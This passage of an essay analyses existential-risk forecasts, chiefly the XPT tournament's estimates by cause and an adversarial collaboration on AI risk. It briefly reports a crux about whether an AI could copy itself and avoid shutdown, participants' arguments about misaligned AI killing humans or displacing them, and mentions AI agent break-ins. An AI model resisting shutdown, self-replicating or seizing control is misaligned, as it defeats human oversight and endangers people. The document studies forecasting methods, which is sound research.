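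Lists of alternatives have a similar problem, as the title of *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* suggests. Suppose someone lists 20 independent ways humanity could die out, each with a real chance of 0.01%, but gives each one 1% because going lower would feel arrogant. The total is then 18% instead of 0.2%. titotal gives the example of an imaginary friend who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and so, out of humility, gives Yellowstone a 5% chance of a giant eruption in the next 50 years. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

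Splitting the probability by cause involves multiplying within each row and adding across the rows, so both errors can occur. They bias the total in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

### Asking the same question in two ways

Estimating the total directly is a useful check because it doesn't involve a list or a chain. For example, it exposed the inconsistency in the superforecasters' figures for Carlsmith's premises. But direct estimates can change greatly with how the question is asked. titotal quotes a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 912 college graduates, whose median estimates were a 5% chance of extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then filled in the X in "1 in X". Their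 median estimates were 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

The estimate for extinction fell by a factor of 750,000, so at least one of the two methods must be badly wrong. titotal blames anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number that comes to mind, and notes that percentages may anchor people too high and lightning may anchor them too low. But the ratio between the answers barely changed. AI's median was 40% of the median for extinction with percentages and 50% with odds. Dividing one median by another is a crude way to get a share, for the reasons above, but the result suggests that people's sense of which danger is larger may be much more stable than their sense of how large each one is.

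### A checklist

- Write down whether each row is the chance of an extinction that counts under that cause, or the chance that the cause would kill everyone if nothing else did first. Add the first kind. For the second kind, multiply the chances of survival if the risks are independent.
- For each cause, estimate how far the *total* would fall without it, and publish that next to the share.
- Check that each estimate averages over futures with and without a great-power war.
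- Combine several people's splits with means, or use means for the shares and another average for the total. Never subtract one median from another to get the residual.
- Divide the largest row into parts and merge the smallest ones, then estimate everything again. If the shares move a lot, report a range.
- At each step of a chain, describe the world in which all the earlier steps have happened before choosing the next number.
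- Estimate the total directly, both as a percentage and as "1 in X", and look for the reason if the answers disagree.

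## Which splits forecasters have accepted

The XPT's organisers asked about extinction from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural disasters. Like the surveys described so far, the XPT had no question about dividing extinction among escalation, unusual actors and a residual. The nearest evidence is how superforecasters and experts divided the risk by hazard, and what happened when the organisers had the two groups argue about it.

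"Accepting" a split could mean using the same categories, agreeing on the shares, or changing one's mind after hearing the other side. The XPT's participants all used the same categories because the organisers had chosen them. They agreed on the shares more than their totals suggest, but very few changed their minds.

### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Clancy (2024) describes its four stages in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*. Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, discussed the questions and revised their answers. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the participants debated and revised their forecasts again. Finally, everyone could read what the other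 teams had written and update once more. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

The organisers promised money for accuracy on questions that resolve in 2024 and 2030, and offered prizes for well-argued written explanations. They couldn't wait until 2100 to award a prize, so for later dates they used reciprocal scoring, in which each participant also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and the best predictions scored higher. This encourages people to take the questions seriously, but it rewards knowing what other people think, which may have little to do with what will happen.

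The organisers' funders worried that discussing how a disease could kill everyone might itself be dangerous. According to Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, participants therefore answered the questions about pathogens in separate surveys before and after the tournament, without giving reasons.

### What each group expected to kill everyone

The table gives each group's median probability of extinction by 2100. The pathogen figures come from the survey after the tournament. The shares are fractions of the listed causes only. Neither the shares nor the last column is part of the XPT's results.

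| Cause | Superforecasters | Share | Experts | Share | Place in the three-way split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 81% | 3% | 66% | Mostly unusual actors |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 16% | 0.55% | 12% | Mostly ordinary escalation |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 2% | 1% | 22% | Divided among all three groups |
| Natural pathogens | 0.0018% | 0.4% | 0.01% | 0.2% | Residual |
| Other natural disasters | 0.0043% | 0.9% | Under 0.09% | Under 2% | Residual |
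| All causes (a separate question) | 1% | | 6% | | |

(The limit of 0.09% is the experts' median for a natural *catastrophe*, which is the more likely event.)

The experts' column combines several panels, none of which answered every question, so its shares are rougher than the superforecasters'. For example, 29 AI specialists answered the AI question, and only seven biology specialists completed the later survey on pathogens.

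The experts' total is six times the superforecasters', but both groups rated AI a much more likely cause of extinction than anything else. They rated nuclear weapons a little under a fifth as likely as AI to cause it. Growiec and Prettner (2026) write in *The Economics of p(doom)* that superintelligent AI is "broadly agreed to be the prime contributor" to the risk of extinction this century. The XPT forecasts support this for extinction but not for catastrophe. Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and AI a 2.13% chance, according to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute.

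If all the risk in the AI row comes from misaligned AI, unusual actors account for 81% to 83% of the superforecasters' listed risk and 66% to 88% of the experts'. The low figures assume that none of the engineered-pathogen risk comes from omnicidal people, and the high figures assume that all of it does. The low figures are less certain than they look, because the AI question covered any extinction that AI causes, including through cults or armies that use it.

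The Forecasting Research Institute reported that experts and superforecasters were closest on nuclear risk and furthest apart on AI. This is true in percentage points, with gaps of about 0.5 for nuclear weapons and 2.6 for AI. But the experts' estimate is about seven times the superforecasters' for nuclear weapons, eight times for AI and a hundred times for engineered pathogens, so the two groups disagree most about the share of the risk that comes from pathogens.

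Hadshar adds that Ord and the superforecasters agree on the ratios between AI, nuclear and natural risk, though not on the size of the risks. But Ord rated AI a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war, and the superforecasters rated it only five times as dangerous. Someone who took the shares from Ord's list would give nuclear war far less weight than either XPT group did.

The organisers also asked people how they would divide money and researchers' time among the risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 and of the time of 100 extra researchers, even though they disagreed eightfold on how dangerous AI is. When asked to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody yet spent anything on these risks, superforecasters put nuclear risk first and AI second in the final survey.

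### Half the risk without a cause

The superforecasters' probabilities for the listed causes add up to 0.47%, which leaves 0.53 percentage points of their 1% estimate for extinction unexplained. The experts' probabilities add up to about 4.6%, which leaves about 1.4 points of their 6% estimate unexplained.

Clancy did a similar subtraction for a model of whether faster science does more good than harm. He wanted the risk from everything except engineered pathogens, and treated the two sources as independent:

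P(no extinction) = P(no extinction from engineered pathogens) × P(no extinction from anything else)

For the experts this gives 1 − 0.94/0.99, or 5.1%. He reports 0.9% for the superforecasters, which is what the same calculation gives with their pre-tournament answer of 0.1% for engineered pathogens (1 − 0.99/0.999 = 0.90%). Their later answer of 0.01% gives 0.99%. The difference hardly affects his model, but removing AI, nuclear weapons and natural causes as well leaves 0.44% with the earlier answer and 0.53% with the later one.

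All these remainders come from medians, which, unlike means, don't necessarily add up to the total. Grilo's annual figures for the main tournament, which exclude answers of zero, include both the median and the mean for all participants together. The shares below are calculated from his figures.

| Cause | Mean annual risk | Share of the mean total | Share of the median total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.120% | 73% | 45% |
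| Nuclear weapons | 0.0208% | 13% | 4% |
| Natural disasters other than disease | 0.0084% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.0158% | 10% | 50% |
| Total | 0.165% | 100% | 100% |

Half the extinction risk has no listed cause if we use medians, but only about a tenth if we use means. That tenth also includes the risk from all pathogens, because the main tournament did not ask about extinction from them. Most of the missing half therefore seems to result from using medians rather than from forecasters expecting that something unlisted will probably kill us.

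However, a few pessimists' estimates dominate the means, so the 73% mostly reflects what those participants fear. One participant in 20 gave an annual risk above 0.857%, or about 49% by 2100.

### Starting a catastrophe and finishing it

The participants also estimated the chance of a catastrophe from each cause. Dividing the median for extinction by the median for catastrophe gives a crude estimate of how likely they thought it was that such a catastrophe would cause extinction.

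| Cause and group | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction, given a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI, experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Engineered pathogens, superforecasters | 0.85% | 0.01% | 1.2% |
| Engineered pathogens, experts | 4% | 1% | 25% |
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |

(The pathogen catastrophe figures are those that Clancy takes from the XPT report. Williams gives 0.8% and 3%.)

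On AI, the groups mostly disagree about whether a catastrophe will happen at all. If one does, both give it roughly a one in five chance of killing everyone. On engineered pathogens, the experts' probability of a catastrophe is about five times the other group's, and their probability that such a catastrophe would kill everyone is about 20 times the other group's. The groups disagreed most about this step from catastrophe to extinction, which Kaufman declined to argue for in public and the organisers kept out of the teams' discussions in the tournament.

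The written arguments about AI covered both ways the last survivors might die. Doubters pointed out that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. They also expected people to defend themselves. Others replied that an AI might use up resources that humans need, or cool the planet to suit its machines, and that living somewhere remote would then not protect people. Some thought that rival AI systems might fight each other and kill humans as a side effect.

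The superforecasters' 1.9% for nuclear weapons is nearly twice the 1% used as the middle value for war in an earlier section, and far above what Rodriguez's analysis of survivors would suggest. Forecasting Research Institute readers found the nuclear figures surprisingly high. One of them, Grilo, thought the forecasters had considered the right things but settled on too high a number.

### Terrorists, states and accidents

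On biological risk, the XPT comes closest to a split by actor. Participants forecast how many deadly events of each type would occur by 2050. An outbreak with a disputed origin counts as a fraction, so if a panel thinks there is a 30% chance that it escaped from a laboratory, it adds 0.3 to the count of laboratory escapes.

| Expected events by 2050 | Superforecasters | Biology experts |
|---|---|---|
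| Laboratory escape that kills at least 1,000 people | 0.68 | 0.5 |
| State attack that kills at least 1,000 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Non-state attack that kills at least 1,000 | 1 | 2 |
| State attack that kills at least 100,000 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Non-state attack that kills at least 100,000 | 0.038 | 0 |

For the smaller events, experts assigned 51% to non-state attackers, 36% to states and 13% to accidents. Snyder-Beattie ranked the three in the same order for biological catastrophes, but gave non-state attackers 80%. Superforecasters divided the smaller attacks evenly between states and others. But for attacks that kill at least 100,000 people, they gave states 80%, close to the reverse of Snyder-Beattie's estimate.

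The table counts attacks with any motive, and even 100,000 deaths is about one person in 80,000 worldwide. It still gives a reason to doubt that the same shares apply to events of every size. The superforecasters evidently thought non-state groups could manage small attacks about as often as states, but would rarely manage large ones.

Participants' reasons were similar to those in the literature. Many doubted that a state would choose a weapon it can't aim when it has bullets, poisons and nuclear weapons. Some thought that disease might appeal to a state without nuclear weapons, or that future technology might make it possible to target a particular population. Most teams expected technology to let more people make a dangerous pathogen, but they disagreed about how hard it would be to make one that was both deadly and contagious. Some said that biological weapons have little strategic value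 except to omnicidal groups. Participants therefore saw a difference between ordinary and unusual actors, but nobody asked them to quantify it.

Forecasts also depended on which past events participants counted. Most counted only attacks that would have met the question's threshold. This gave them a starting rate of zero for everything except state attacks that killed at least 1,000 people, for which they could cite Japan's use of disease against China in the Second World War. Others wanted to include failed attempts. A forecaster who thinks Aum failed only for technical reasons would presumably agree.

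Oddly, the experts' median for very large attacks was zero, but their extinction estimate was a hundred times the superforecasters'. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with the separate routes to disaster. Alternatively, the experts may have had in mind a route that the questions left out, such as an AI that releases a pathogen itself. The dates may also explain some of this discrepancy, because the attack questions stop at 2050 and the extinction questions at 2100. Nearly half the panel could also have expected such attacks even though the median was zero.

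### How far apart individuals were

Forecasts varied widely within each group, which the medians don't show. By Grilo's figures, the highest forecast for all causes was an annual risk of 4.04%, which compounds to about 96% by 2100. Five of 157 people gave extinction a probability of exactly zero.

| Cause | 95th percentile divided by 5th | Answers of exactly zero |
|---|---|---|
| All causes | 68,000 | 5 of 157 |
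| AI | 489,000 | 7 of 163 |
| Nuclear weapons | 5,760 | 10 of 161 |
| Natural disasters other than disease | 66,500 | 9 of 159 |

Superforecasters gave all five zeros for total extinction and most of the other zeros. Taken literally, a zero means no evidence could change the forecaster's mind. Grilo assumes these forecasters meant a probability too small to be worth writing down.

On this measure, people differed about 85 times as much over AI as over nuclear weapons, which helps explain why AI's share depends so much on the choice of average. The XPT report's confidence intervals for total extinction, 0.55% to 1.23% for superforecasters and 3.41% to 10% for experts, can make forecasters seem to agree more than they did. They describe uncertainty about the *median member* of each group. They indicate very little about how much the members disagreed, and nothing about how likely the median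 is to be right.

Nobody tested whether the XPT's participants would, like members of the public, give far lower answers in odds than in percentages. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on them, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic replied that even a much smaller effect could be enormous. If odds lowered the superforecasters' answers by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by 10,000, the experts' answers would become the lower of the two. Another commenter wanted a new experiment that used the same examples in both formats, because the original had changed the examples along with the format.

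### Whether argument brought the groups together

*The Extinction Tournament* explains that the tournament was meant to produce a consensus combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill. After four months of discussion, neither group had changed the other's views much.

Karger and colleagues find this hard to explain if participants were weighing evidence as Bayes' rule requires, and easier to explain if they were looking for evidence that supported what they already thought, especially on distant questions where they would never be embarrassed by being proved wrong. The researchers report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were about AI in the long run.

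Former participants gave more mundane reasons in the discussion of the results. One said that a single early forecast took him about 90 minutes, that replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own argument, and that his team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another said a written comment thread had never changed his mind about anything so complicated. In addition, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters left before the end.

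The clearest change was that superforecasters and experts moved further apart on engineered pathogens. Before the tournament, superforecasters gave these pathogens a 0.1% chance of causing extinction and experts gave them 1%. Afterwards, the superforecasters' median was 0.01% and the experts' was still about 1%, so the gap had grown from tenfold to about a hundredfold. Some of this growth may be due to a change in who answered, because 89 superforecasters and 14 experts took the first survey but only 73 and seven took the second.

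In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with an adversarial collaboration, a joint project between people who disagree. It brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

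| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |

These are median probabilities that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined here as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Three of the six people in the worried group who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started to pay attention to AI after the release of GPT-4, so the group's lower median isn't good evidence of persuasion.

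The sceptics and the worried group disagreed about when AI would far surpass humans at everything, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how well society would respond, and whether killing every human would remain difficult even for an advanced AI. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each side could summarise the other's case well. Different expectations about whether powerful AI will arrive don't seem to explain it either, because the sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks, and the worried group gave 88%.

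The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinctions of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The worried group was also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps.

The participants looked for *cruxes*, meaning events before 2030 that would change their forecasts. A worried participant who gave a 25% risk might expect to lower it to 6.2% if a particular event happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. If the event has a 20% chance, the average is 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. The average must match the current forecast because nobody can consistently expect to change their mind in a known direction. A crux is more useful when the two possible forecasts are further apart.

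One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The sceptics wanted demonstrations more than arguments, and the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 are closer to what they asked for.

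The two sides were much closer when asked about a longer period and a wider range of outcomes. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people very unhappy within the next thousand years. The worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force in the world by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Much of their disagreement about 2100 is therefore about timing. They could still disagree strongly about whether AI will ever kill everyone, because the thousand-year question also covered outcomes with billions of survivors.

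McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, looked for better cruxes by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters. They turned the interviews into 75 questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how each result would change their probability that AI causes extinction by 2100. The researchers scored each question by how much a forecaster would learn from its answer, as a percentage of what they would learn from knowing for certain whether AI had caused extinction. The top question, "AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual", scored 6.3%, while the best of ten popular questions from existing forecasting sites scored 0.28%.

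Superforecasters found questions about concrete harm most informative, while experts also valued the question of whether researchers had aligned AI with human goals. So few people took part that this difference is only suggestive. The superforecasters' fifth most informative question was whether extinction-level pathogens would be feasible. Some of the AI risk they forecast probably involves pathogens, so the XPT's rows for AI and pathogens may overlap.

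### How much weight the numbers can bear

The most basic objection is that nobody would be left to score an extinction forecast that was too low. Short-run questions are a partial substitute. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. This removes one reason for preferring the superforecasters' lower numbers, but gives no reason to prefer the experts' numbers. Even if one group had clearly done better, that would have settled little, because people who disagreed about AI extinction had often made similar short-run forecasts.

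Reciprocal scores seem to support low estimates, because in both groups the people who best predicted others' answers gave lower risks. The top fifth of superforecasters put AI extinction by 2100 at 0.088% and the top fifth of AI experts put it at 0.24%, which shrinks the gap between the groups from eightfold to less than threefold. But there were only five experts in that top fifth. Hadshar also points out that the superforecasters scored better because they were better at predicting one another, and they are a small community who have spent years discussing forecasts. Both groups were about equally good at predicting the experts.

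Recruitment may have made the experts too pessimistic. The organisers looked for them partly through groups that work on existential risk. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that takes extinction risk unusually seriously, compared with 9% of superforecasters. "Expert" was also a broad label, and eight of the 14 biology experts were graduate students. One commenter suspected that specialists who agree to spend months debating human extinction are unusually open to strange ideas, and proposed testing this with a comparison group of academics from unrelated fields.

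This is a good reason to discount the experts' totals but a weaker reason to discount their shares, because they clearly weren't just repeating Ord's list, the best known in that movement. They put nuclear extinction at 0.55%, more than five times Ord's figure for existential catastrophe from nuclear war, which is a broader category than extinction.

Forecasters outside the tournament were more worried about AI than the superforecasters were. Hadshar's comparison gives a Metaculus forecast of 1.9% for AI extinction by 2100, five times the superforecasters' median. AI accounts for about 94% of the total when this forecast is added to Metaculus's near-extinction figures for nuclear war (0.06%) and biotechnology (0.07%). Its share of extinction risk alone would be higher, because near-extinction can leave many survivors. One commenter on the XPT noted that Metaculus and Samotsvety both have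 strong records and both rate AI risk higher than the average superforecaster does. He added that this is a tiny sample, drawn from people who influence each other.

The superforecasters may also have underestimated how fast AI would advance. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. They gave a median chance of 2.75% that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2100, which would be a rough sign that AI had transformed the economy. AI experts put the chance at 25%.

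In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction if AI that can fully replace human labour arrives by 2070.

| | AI extinction by 2100 | Extinction by 2100, given such AI by 2070 | Extinction by 2200, given such AI by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.225% | 1% | 3% |
| Experts | 2% | 6% | 7% |

(The first column differs from the earlier table because fewer people answered this survey.)

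The superforecasters' estimate more than quadruples when they assume that such AI arrives on time, but it is still only a sixth of the experts'. Slow timelines therefore explain only a small part of the gap. The superforecasters may have underestimated how much they would change their minds, as people do with later steps in a chain. If we accept their 1% and use it for AI in the first table, AI's share of the listed causes rises from 81% to 92%, and nuclear weapons' share falls from 16% to 7%.
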